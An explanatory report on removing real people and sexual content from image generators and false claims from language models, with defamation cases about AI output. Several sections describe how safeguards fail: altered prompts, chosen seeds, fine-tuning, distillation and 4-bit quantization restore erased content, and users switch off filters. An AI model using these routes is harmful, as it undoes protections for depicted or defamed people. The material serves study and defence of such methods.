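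The report to the provider can be short, but it should include the saved record of each false answer, the number of hits and tries for the person and the controls, whether search was on, and the result of the search for a source. It should also say that the accusation is false and include any proof. If a sexual image of an adult has appeared, the tester should give the prompt and the time but not attach the image. If a sexual image seems to show a child, the tester should not copy it or share it with anyone, and should report it to the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US.

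Tarnbrook should keep some of her test wordings out of her report to the provider. A provider can fix the exact questions it receives but miss other ways of asking them, and she can check for this with the wordings she held back. She should run this check more than once, because Microsoft's false answers about Bernklau stopped after a complaint but returned within days.

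## Removing a person or sexual content from image models

A developer who learns that an image generator sexualizes a named person can act on the training pictures, the model's weights, the prompts or the finished images. Most research concerns the weights. Concept erasure changes them so that the generator no longer depicts a chosen person or type of content, such as a particular actor or nudity.

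### Training a generator away from a concept

At each step, a diffusion generator predicts the noise that it should remove. Adding a name to the prompt changes the prediction, and that change is what the name contributes to the picture. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned this contribution into a training target:

ε_new(xₜ, c, t) ← ε_old(xₜ, t) − η [ε_old(xₜ, c, t) − ε_old(xₜ, t)]

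In this equation, xₜ is the unfinished picture at step t, c is the prompt for the concept to erase, and ε is the predicted noise. The bracket contains the concept's contribution. With η at 0, the model would learn to treat the name like an empty prompt. Gandikota and colleagues usually set η at 1, which shifts the prediction by the same amount as the name did, but in the opposite direction. If the original model predicts 0.5 with the name and 0.2 without it, the new target is −0.1.

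They repeated the following steps 1,000 times:

1. The copy in training produces an unfinished picture from the prompt for the concept.
2. The original model, which stays unchanged, predicts the noise in that picture twice, with the prompt and without it.
3. The formula combines the two predictions into a target.
4. The training program adjusts the copy's weights to bring its own prediction closer to the target.

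The method needs the person's name but no photographs. Some later methods replace the empty prompt with a chosen substitute. In *PECKER*, for example, Ma, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to draw "a middle-aged man" when the prompt named Brad Pitt.

The effect depends on which weights the training changes. When Gandikota and colleagues changed only the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the picture, a painter's style disappeared when the prompt named him, and other styles barely changed. Changing the other layers removed a concept even from pictures whose prompts didn't mention it. They recommend changing the cross-attention layers to remove named styles and the other layers to remove nudity. A person's name resembles a named style in this respect, but changing only the cross-attention layers may leave the person's likeness in the others.

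### Editing the connecting layers directly

Cross-attention uses two matrices to convert the prompt's embeddings into numbers that the denoising network can use. A method called Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new matrices directly instead of training them. According to *Concept Corrector* (2025), it aligns what the layers produce for the target with what they produce for a substitute. For a person, this could mean

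W_new · e(name) ≈ W_old · e("a person")

where e is the embedding and W is one of the matrices. The developer can also list concepts whose results should stay the same.

This kind of edit can miss other embeddings that lead to the same picture. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced RECE, which uses the edited matrices to find an embedding that could still produce the target, erases that embedding too, and repeats the process.

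Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and subtract the target's direction from the prompt's embeddings each time someone requests a picture. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) points out that one copy of the model can then serve many erasure requests. But the protection lasts only while the operator keeps this step running.

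### How researchers measure success

Researchers usually check whether a person has been removed by running the generated pictures through the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source program that recognizes famous faces but makes mistakes. In *VisualErase* (2026), after several attempts to bring back an erased singer, the detector still found her in a small share of the pictures, but the pictures behind three of those results showed no recognizable likeness. The detector also can't show whether a private person has been removed. Ma and colleagues also count pictures without any face, because a model that had stopped drawing faces would otherwise pass the test.

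The usual test for nudity is to generate images from 4,703 prompts in the I2P benchmark and count the exposed body parts with a program called NudeNet. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) reports 743 detections for the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. Armpits, bellies and feet account for 381 of these (51%), so the total is a poor measure of sexual content.

Counts from different papers aren't comparable either. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports 1,234 detections for the same unaltered model, 291 after an erasure method called Concept Ablation, and 372 after UCE. Wójcik and colleagues report 838 after Concept Ablation and 182 after UCE. Their counts reverse the ranking of the two methods and make Concept Ablation worse than no erasure.

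Two further scores measure how much of its general ability the model keeps. FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match their prompts, and higher is better.

### Removing 100 people at once

Wójcik and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from one model and tried to keep 100 others. Their method, UnHype, uses a small second network that takes the prompt's CLIP embedding as input and produces an add-on for the generator. The add-on steers the picture away from an erased person if the prompt concerns one, and should do almost nothing otherwise.

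| Method | Erased people still recognized | Other celebrities recognized | Combined score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 20.41% | 33.28% | 46.93 | 12.44 |
| RECE | 23.98% | 37.85% | 50.54 | 13.36 |
| MACE | 3.52% | 81.81% | 88.54 | 15.39 |
| TRCE | 5.11% | 85.32% | 89.85 | 12.79 |
| UnHype | 0.46% | 86.35% | 92.48 | 12.81 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of erased people's pictures without a recognizable likeness and the share of other celebrities' pictures with one:

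H = 2 / [1 / (1 − erased recognized) + 1 / (others recognized)]

A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so a method can't score well by erasing everybody.

UCE has the best FID in the table, but the detector recognized the people UCE should have kept in only a third of their pictures. A good score for general image quality evidently doesn't show that a model can still draw the people it was meant to keep. For UnHype, the detector failed to recognize such people in 14% of their pictures. The table has no row for the unaltered model, so some of those failures may involve people the generator never drew well.

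Averages can also hide individual failures. If every erased celebrity had the same number of pictures, an average of 0.46% could mean that one person was still recognizable in 46% of their pictures and the other 99 people in none. Someone who asked to be removed would need the result for their own pictures.

Wójcik and colleagues report that nudity detections fell from 743 to 8 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 605 to 32 in Flux.1 [dev], a newer generator. Image quality, measured by FID, improved slightly in the first model and worsened slightly in the second. Other methods have removed less nudity or reduced image quality more. *Z-Erase* (2026) reports 649 detections before erasure in Z-Image Turbo, another newer generator. A basic version of the paper's method reduced detections to 206 but worsened FID from 26.33 to 29.65. Adding a term that protects other content brought FID back to 26.42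 but raised detections to 235.

Gandikota and colleagues had measured the same trade-off by varying η:

| η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

### Damage to similar people and things

Erasing a concept from an image model tends to damage the model's images of similar things. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tested models from which researchers had erased "cat". After erasure with a method called Receler, a classifier recognized 5% of the generated cats, but recognition also fell from 94% to 12% for lynxes and from 100% to 27% for tigers. The classifier still recognized every house and hot-air balloon. Gandikota's method did less harm to tigers, 94% of which were recognized, but it left 47% of British Shorthair cats recognizable. If the same pattern holds for people, thoroughly removing one person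 could also affect images of people who look like them or have a similar name, and the average for 100 other celebrities would hardly show it.

Erasing nudity from an image model can also impair its ability to draw people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, found that several erasure methods stopped models from drawing a clothed person when prompted with "a person". They attribute this to CLIP, which may give overlapping embeddings to concepts that often appear together. Their CARE score measures the damage by prompting the model for a concept that should remain, such as "person", and checking how often CLIP ranks that word above 80 unrelated ones for the resulting picture. The score correlated closely with human counts (0.905).

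Wagner and Cetinic found that popular generators strongly link "woman" with nudity, so this damage may affect women more than men. A developer could check by calculating the CARE score separately for "woman" and "man".

### Removing the pair instead of its parts

The harm comes from showing a real person in a sexual way, but benchmarks mostly test the removal of people and of sexual content separately. Wójcik and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, *VisualErase* and *Z-Erase* all cover both celebrities and nudity, but as different tasks. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) tests the removal of two actors by checking whether they and three others remain recognizable, a test that doesn't involve sexual content. No published benchmark seems to measure how often a named person still appears nude after either the person or nudity has been erased.

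In principle, a model can't make sexual images of an actress if it can't draw her or can't draw nudity, so removing either is enough. But removing the actress also prevents harmless pictures of her, and it protects nobody else. Removing nudity also protects people whose names were never listed for removal, but it prevents some art and medical illustration.

Neither removal is complete, however, and what remains may affect some names more than others. Suppose a classifier flags 30% of pictures made with an actress's name and 20% of those made with control names before nudity erasure, and 2% and 0.2% afterwards. Flagged pictures of her have fallen by 93%, but her name is now ten times as likely as a control name to produce one, up from 1.5 times. A benchmark that counts body parts across thousands of prompts without her name would show that nudity fell, but not that this ratio rose.

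Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, developed a method, CoGFD, for removing a combination while keeping its parts. Their main example is "kids drink wine", where children and wine are each harmless. One language model first lists other combinations that express the same theme, such as "boys drink beer", and a second checks the list. Training then minimizes

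L = α · exp(−D(pair)) + (1 − α) · exp(D(first part) + D(second part) + …)

D measures how much the altered model's noise predictions differ from the original's during the early steps, when the main shapes form. The first term rewards changes to how the model draws the pair, and the second penalizes changes to how it draws each part alone.

In one test, Nie and colleagues erased 100 pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in a sketch style, one pair at a time. A classifier then recognized the object in 93.7% of pictures that shared only the object with the erased pair, and the style in 92.2% of pictures that shared only the style, compared with 98.8% in the unaltered model. With Gandikota's method, the figures were 47.5% and 41.1%.

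None of this work involved a real person. Nie and colleagues' ten harmful themes include underage drinking, weapons in schools and smoking during pregnancy, but none pairs a name with sexual content. Dai and colleagues also work on prompts with several elements, but their benchmarks cover objects, styles and unsafe content in general.

If CoGFD were applied to a person's name and nudity, it would target the association between them and preserve the model's ability to draw ordinary pictures of the person. By design, the model could still draw the person and nudity separately, which might make the combination easier to restore. A developer would also have to repeat the process for every person who needs protection.

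### How erased content returns

In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users couldn't circumvent their method even with access to the weights. Later tests contradict this.

Rewording a prompt can be enough to bring back a removed concept. Dai and colleagues describe a model that still drew a poodle when asked for one, even though the concept "mammal" had supposedly been removed. Deliberately altered prompts get around removal more often. In a comparison that Wójcik and colleagues cite, Gandikota's method still produced nudity in 3.2% of pictures from ordinary test prompts and 43.2% from altered ones. For UCE, the figures were 20.0% and 70.5%. UnHype produced no nudity in the same test, but with only 95 prompts, the true rate could still be about 3%.

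Whether erased content returns also depends on the random noise from which each picture starts. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) took prompts that had produced no nudity from the benchmark's fixed starting point and changed only the noise. With some erasure methods, nudity returned in up to 55% of pictures, without any attack on the model. They argue that a concept appears only from certain starting points, and that a short erasure run misses many of these if it samples all starting points evenly. Giving more weight to the risky starting points reduced the returns by 67.2% on average across four methods. A test that makes only one picture per prompt can therefore miss most of the problem.

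Further training can also undo an erasure. Kim and colleagues note that training on a few example pictures is often enough to restore an erased concept, and users already make custom models of real people in a similar way.

Erased content can also return when developers speed up a model. Many generators now have a "distilled" version, which learns from a slower model to finish a picture in two to eight steps instead of 50 or more. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that an erasure in the slow model may not carry over to the fast one, and that unwanted content can even become more common there. They recommend erasing the content from the version that people will use.

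Developers can't apply a better removal method to copies of a model that people have already downloaded. They can release a corrected model, but those people can keep using and sharing the old one.

### Filtering the data or blocking the name

Filtering the training pictures deals with the problem earliest but takes the most computing. Stability AI removed most explicit pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and Gandikota and colleagues report that training the model took 150,000 GPU-hours. On the I2P prompts, it produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4 and 134 for version 1.4 after erasure. Users also complained that its pictures were worse. Training is too expensive to repeat with and without the filter, so nobody knows how much of either change the filter caused.

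Erasure is far cheaper than training a new model. Patel and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on one GPU, which would cost 50 cents at a hypothetical $2 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, training Stable Diffusion 2.0 would cost $300,000.

A developer might not need to find every picture of a person to filter them out of the training data. For older generators, it could be enough to get the number of pictures below the imitation threshold, which Verma and colleagues estimated at a few hundred. But the filtering would only take effect in the next model, and the developer would have to search for the person's face as well as their name.

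Blocking a name in prompts takes effect immediately and needs almost no computing power. A simple block compares the prompt with a list of names. Latent Guard, a system described in *Concept Corrector*, instead checks the prompt's embedding for listed concepts, so it may also catch other wordings. The main drawback for users is that blocking a name also stops ordinary pictures of that person and of anyone who shares the name. The block also doesn't protect people who aren't on the list, and Patel and colleagues say users can often get past safety filters.

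A block could instead apply only when a prompt combines a name with a sexual request. This targets the harm more closely, but it would miss requests that don't mention nudity, such as the prompt for Grok's video of the singer. An output filter could catch these cases by checking the generated image or video. Such filters work best on services that the developer runs. The first Stable Diffusion came with one, but users could switch it off because the code was public.

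Blocking or erasing a name doesn't help when the user supplies a photograph, as in most of the Grok cases. Protection then has to come from limiting what the model will draw or checking the finished picture. A filter that looks only for nudity would still pass many of the pictures that put women in bikinis without their consent.

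## Removing or correcting claims about a person in language models

Someone a chatbot has falsely accused usually wants it to stop making the accusation and give the true account instead. Most research deals only with stopping the accusation. This field is called unlearning, and it tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. Retraining the model without the data would be the surest method, but this is too expensive for a large model, so researchers adjust the trained model's weights.

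### Training a model to forget

Most methods need a "forget set" of text to remove and a "retain set" of text that the model should still handle well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the usual objective, which training minimizes:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_retain is either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set. A larger α protects more of the model's other knowledge but weakens the forgetting. The methods differ mainly in L_forget. *Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives three common versions, in which y is the answer to forget, and p_old and p_new are its probabilities in the original and altered models.

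| Method | L_forget |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log p_new(y) |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | (2/β) · log[1 + (p_new(y) / p_old(y))^β] |
| Refusal training | −log p_new("I don't know") |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make an unwanted answer less likely. The logarithm of the answer's probability has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it until the model produces gibberish. Negative preference optimization (NPO) starts with updates of the same strength but weakens them as the answer becomes less likely. With β set to 0.1, they fall to about 18% of their initial strength once the answer is ten billion times less probable than before. An answer of many tokens can reach that point quickly.

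Fact editing tries to replace a stored fact instead of suppressing it. ROME, a well-known method from 2022, treats one layer of the network as a memory in which a matrix W turns a key k (the model's representation of a name) into a value v (what the model recalls about it). ROME first finds a value that makes the model produce the new fact. It then calculates a new matrix:

minimize ‖W_new K − V‖² subject to W_new k = v

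K and V are other keys and their values, which the edit should change as little as possible. For Brian Hood, the edit would make the model likely to complete a sentence about his role in the bribery case with "whistleblower".

Editing is less reliable in practice than early tests suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested ROME and a newer method, WISE, on Llama 2, a 2023 model. Both did much worse in tests that resembled ordinary question answering than in the usual, more artificial ones. Editing what a model says about a person can also involve many facts, and *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) points out that separate edits to several prompts about the same person can be inconsistent with one another.

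### Benchmarks with real people

Liu and colleagues built RETURN, a benchmark of 2,492 people from Wikipedia with 20 questions about each. They tested Llama 3 8B on the 466 people it could already answer questions about accurately, and tried to remove its knowledge of a tenth of them while preserving its knowledge of the rest. They trained on half of each person's questions and tested on the other half. The forget score is the percentage drop in accuracy on questions about the people to be forgotten, and the retain score is the percentage of the original accuracy that remains on questions about the others.

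Refusal training without a retain set scored 96 for forgetting but only 3 for retaining, because the model refused to answer questions about almost everyone. Adding a retain set changed the scores to 90 for forgetting and 61 for retaining. Liu and colleagues then put the person's name into the refusal ("I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about…") and added more training questions, which changed the scores to 81 and 76. NPO with a retain set scored only 33 for forgetting and 81 for retaining.

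The RWKU benchmark (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) covers 200 very famous people. It has 13,131 probes of what the model should forget and 11,379 of related knowledge that it should keep. For example, a model that has forgotten Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. More than half of the forget probes are "adversarial". Some are in another language, for instance, and others give a description and ask for the name. The researchers supplied no forget set and instead had the model write its own texts about each person.

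The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people whom the researchers removed from the model one at a time. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the correct answer appears in the output.

| Method | Fill in the blank | Plain question | Adversarial | Related knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
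| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| Instruction in the prompt to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |

After refusal training, the model seldom answered a plain question correctly, but it still got most fill-in-the-blank prompts right. Someone who tested it only with questions would conclude that the knowledge was gone.

Both benchmarks measure whether the correct answer disappears, but not what replaces it. Jin and colleagues found that refusal training usually led to a refusal, while gradient ascent and NPO tended to produce a wrong answer. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that was meant to forget that a man's blood type is AB−. After one kind of unlearning it answered A+, and after another it repeated the word "postal".

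A wrong answer about a person's criminal case may do harm, unlike one about their blood type. Unlearning could leave a model that recognizes a name but lacks the facts about the person, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to fabricate in that situation. Neither benchmark counts how many wrong answers are demeaning, so nobody knows how often removing one claim leads to a new false one.

### What remains in the weights

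Later work has tested whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to forget Elon Musk, then gave it multiple-choice questions that described him without naming him and asked which other fact belonged to the same person. They kept only questions that the original model had answered correctly by identifying him.

After NPO, the similarity between the model's direct answers about Musk and the correct ones fell from 0.31 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model still got 64.9% of the multiple-choice questions right, and its written reasoning contained his name in 92.2% of cases. For little-known people, the name never appeared in the reasoning, yet the model still chose correctly 60% to 90% of the time, so a check for the name alone would miss some of what remains. Recognizing an answer in a list is easier than producing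 it, so these figures reflect what the weights still contain, not what an ordinary user would see.

Two studies of model internals suggest why so much remains. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal states before and after unlearning and found little change in the first two-thirds of the layers. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that most methods mainly change the final layers. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a removed fact may also follow from others that the model still has. After an accusation is removed, a model could still infer it if it links the person with the victim, the court and the sentence.

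### How removed knowledge comes back

Chen and colleagues tested 19 methods for making a language model forget personal details such as email addresses. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on emails from the company Enron that a US regulator had made public, then applied the methods. They then trained the altered models further on 50 examples. The table shows the share of details that the models gave correctly.

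| Model | Asked directly | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% |

The bottom row is the target. Its value isn't zero after further training, probably because many work addresses follow a pattern that a model can learn from a few examples. Gradient ascent and NPO look almost perfect in the middle column but leave most of the details recoverable. RMU, which directly alters the model's internal representations, comes close to the target, but the model's score on unrelated questions fell from 27.4 to 8.4.

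Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had found the same weakness with general knowledge. They trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning on other removed facts, which could not be inferred from the ones used in training.

Further training may bring back a removed claim even if the new data doesn't mention the person. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues made a model forget ten invented authors, then trained it on harmless questions. Questions with the same wording as the removed ones, but about different authors, restored the forgotten names much more effectively than questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or jobs, which did little. A company that adapts an unlearned model to its own customer questions could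 bring back a removed claim by accident. In the study, rewriting the text to be forgotten in many different sentence forms before unlearning greatly reduced this relearning.

Compression can undo unlearning too. Developers often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this in October 2024 with news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods that also protected other knowledge, the model retained an average of 21% of the material at full precision and 83% after compression to 4 bits per weight.

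The reason is rounding. In the simplest scheme, the step between the values that a weight can take is

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears, while at 8 bits they round to different values. As *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains, unlearning methods keep their changes small to protect the rest of the model, and this is why 4-bit rounding erases so many of them.

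Newer work suggests much of this problem is avoidable. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, traced it to the unlearning software. Several widely used programs round every weight to a 16-bit format after each training step, so very small changes are lost instead of accumulating. In two of these programs, 83% to 95% of the weights never changed. The weights that did change were close to zero, where some 4-bit formats erase the change.

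Yuan and Yuan switched to rounding up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, which lets small changes accumulate. In a Llama 2 model, this reduced the score for reproducing removed news articles after compression from 30.2 to 0.09. That model had forgotten more than it should have, but the fix also worked when they stopped training earlier, with compression raising the score by 2.1 points instead of 24.9. *KUDA* (2026) describes another method whose forgetting mostly survives compression.

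### Damage to what the model knows about others

Every method in the RWKU table lowered the score for related knowledge, and the methods that made models forget more usually lowered it further. In Maharjan and Liu's experiment, Qwen3-8B kept about three-quarters of its accuracy on Musk's "neighbors", while Llama 3 8B kept about half or less. Enlarging the forget set to cover more of what a model knows about a person tends to increase the damage to related knowledge, according to *Consistency-Aware Editing*.

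Developers also can't easily predict who else a removal will affect. Chen and colleagues removed the details of only some Enron employees and found that the model lost the other employees' details to almost the same degree. The loss for each person was almost uncorrelated with their place in the company's email network (−0.05). It was much more strongly correlated with whether their data and a removed person's data pushed the weights in similar directions during training (0.73). A developer who checks only the colleagues and relatives of a removed person could therefore miss most of the damage.

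Removing many people at once is harder still. When Jin and colleagues tried groups of 10 to 50 people, gradient ascent began to break the model at 30. NPO could not make the model forget the group without damaging its other abilities. Refusal training was the most stable. Of the methods in this 2024 test, only refusal training might let a provider handle thousands of requests.

### Why deletion fits this problem badly

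Unlearning research grew out of privacy and copyright, where the model has learned something real that it should not reveal. A false accusation is a different problem, and Magnussen and Böhme argue that unlearning can solve only part of it. They see it as useful for removing outdated or wrong training data and for suppressing a false statement that somebody has already found and reported, but neither use supplies the correct information.

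Of their eight dimensions of error, they consider wrong facts, wrong locations and outdated information fairly easy to address, because these mostly require removal. Errors of role, relation, identity, context and inference are harder. But their category of wrong facts includes the false accusation against Jonathan Turley, which no newspaper had published. Such a fabrication has no training document to remove, so wrong facts are easy to address only when the model learned them from a training document.

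A developer could use the chatbot's own false answer as the forget set. That would make this one accusation less likely, but the model could fabricate a different one in response to the same question, because it would still tend to guess. Magnussen and Böhme suggest changing that tendency by penalizing wrong answers about people more heavily in later training, or by teaching models to decline questions about people who aren't famous. This would protect people who never complain, but the model would also give fewer correct answers.

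When a model gives a person the wrong role in a real event, as it did with Hood and Martin Bernklau, deletion would also remove the true link between the person and the event. Correcting the role while keeping that link is a task for fact editing, which RETURN and RWKU don't test. A suitable benchmark would include questions about whistleblowers, reporters, lawyers and witnesses, and would count an answer as correct only if it mentioned the case and gave the right role.

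Correcting a namesake error requires the model to tell two people apart, but most unlearning methods target a name. If a teacher shares a name with a convicted fraudster, training the model to refuse questions about that name blocks accurate information about both people. Training it to forget the conviction also removes accurate information about the fraudster. To separate the two, the model would need more details, such as their ages, towns and jobs, which a private person may not want it to learn.

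Staufer notes that unlearning methods assume someone already knows what to remove, but finding out what a model has stored about a person is an unsolved problem. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) adds that the results depend heavily on the quality of the forget set, the examples of what the model should unlearn. A person who knows of only one false answer can't provide a good forget set.

### Blocking a name

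An output filter checks text after the model produces it and leaves the weights unchanged. It is fast and needs few resources, and it works whether the model stored the false claim, fabricated it or retrieved it from the web. Microsoft's block on Bernklau's name was such a filter.

OpenAI similarly blocked certain names. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write one of them. The blocked names included Hood's, Turley's and David Mayer, a name many people share. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it lifted that block.

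Such a block stops the false accusation, but it also removes everything true about the person. Magnussen and Böhme warn that readers and potential employers may no longer find Bernklau's journalism, which could harm his income and reputation. They argue that silence about a person, like false information, takes away that person's control over how others see them. The harm grows as people use chatbots instead of search engines.

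As with image generators, blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it. A chatbot that stops at the name can't finish summarizing a report or an email that contains it. The block also wouldn't stop an answer that repeats the false accusation about "the court reporter from Tübingen" without giving the name.

A narrower filter could block only answers that combine the name with an accusation. This would keep Bernklau's work visible in general, but his work is about crime, so the filter would have to make the same distinction between roles that Copilot got wrong. It would have to block a false statement that he abused children while allowing a true one that he reported on an abuse trial, or a correction that mentions the false accusation to deny it.

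### Answers drawn from web search

Changing a model's weights doesn't change the web pages that a chatbot retrieves. Suppose Microsoft had removed everything about Bernklau from the model behind Copilot. A user who asked about him with search on would still receive an answer based on his court reports, and the model could still confuse him with the defendants he wrote about. This error might become more likely, because the model would no longer have stored knowledge that he is a journalist.

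If a model accurately repeats a false claim from a web page, the remedy is to correct the page or exclude it from the search results. If the page is true and the model misreads it, the remedy is to make the model better at tracking who did what, because excluding the page would hide accurate reporting.

A provider could also add a short, verified note, such as "Martin Bernklau is a journalist who reported on these trials", to the prompt whenever someone asks about a person the model is known to misdescribe. The note would keep the person's true role and would work with search on or off. How well it worked would depend on the model. In Jin and colleagues' test, an instruction to act as if the model had forgotten someone cut Llama 3's overall forget score from 79.6 to 12.8, but cut the score of Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model, only from 51.8 to 36.0. A note that corrects a false claim may be easier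 for a model to follow than an instruction to forget.

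## Defamation law and false statements by AI systems

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. It developed around human speakers and publishers, and courts are now working out how it applies to AI-generated text. Only one of the main American cases has reached a ruling on the evidence, and the AI company won. A German court has ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishing companies in its AI search summaries.

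The rules vary between US states, but Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), an overview by a law firm, lists four things that a plaintiff has to prove:

1. The defendant made a false statement of fact about the plaintiff.
2. The statement reached someone other than the plaintiff, which lawyers call publication.
3. The defendant was at fault.
4. The statement harmed the plaintiff's reputation.

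How much fault a plaintiff has to prove depends on whether they are a private person or a public figure. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, this doesn't require ill will. The US Supreme Court set this standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect free speech, and it applies in every state.

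### The American cases

| Case | What the AI system falsely conveyed, according to the plaintiff | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | A judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | A former FBI operative was serving a life sentence for murder | Part of the case went ahead in September 2026 |
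| LTL LED v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general had sued a solar company, Wolf River Electric | A federal court returned the case to a state court in January 2026 |
| Battle v. Microsoft | An aerospace educator had gone to prison for a seditious conspiracy | A judge sent the case to arbitration in October 2024 |
| Doe v. xAI | A woman had posed for sexualized photographs | She filed the case in January 2026 |

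The Starbuck and Keene rulings came early in the cases, so they are weak evidence of who will win. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. If the case continues, it moves to discovery, where each side has to hand over documents and answer questions. The judge can then grant summary judgment, which ends the case without a trial, if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

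In January 2024, a Georgia court allowed Mark Walters's defamation case against OpenAI to continue, in a brief *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*. Sixteen months later, the court granted OpenAI summary judgment.

Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on July 24, 2026 (Adams, 2026). Under Delaware's lenient standard, she asked only whether Robby Starbuck could possibly win. Google had assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so she didn't decide that question. Federal courts require somewhat more than a possibility. James Keene's claim met that standard in September, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026).

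In a namesake error, Microsoft's Bing confused Jeffery Battle, an educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. After accurately describing the educator, its summary continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison", which was true only of the terrorist. The educator's case may never produce a published decision, because it went to arbitration, which is private.

### Whether a reader would take the output as fact

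Walters lost his defamation suit against OpenAI partly because the ChatGPT user was Riehl, a journalist. Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT falsely described the complaint as one against Walters for fraud and embezzlement.

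The court ruled that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. ChatGPT had responded that it couldn't open the document and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms of use included a warning about errors. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT produced made-up answers, and he had the real complaint to check against. Within about 90 minutes, he had established that the answer was false.

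In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman points out that such lawsuits would be pointless if disclaimers alone were enough to defeat them. But the court relied on much more than disclaimers. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant may not know how often models fabricate, and has no original document to check the answer against.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, reach many people in that position. The Overview about Wolf River Electric cited sources, which made the false claim look reliable, although the company says they didn't support it. In Keene's case, Google argued in January 2026 that ordinary users wouldn't take an Overview as fact because of its disclaimers, according to a report by Mealey's (*Google*, 2026). Judge Thomas Durkin didn't dismiss the case on that ground. The two sides disagreed about whether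 a disclaimer had appeared at all, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

Adams postponed the question too, because she had no evidence of how Google worded its warnings, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read the claims about Starbuck had seen them.

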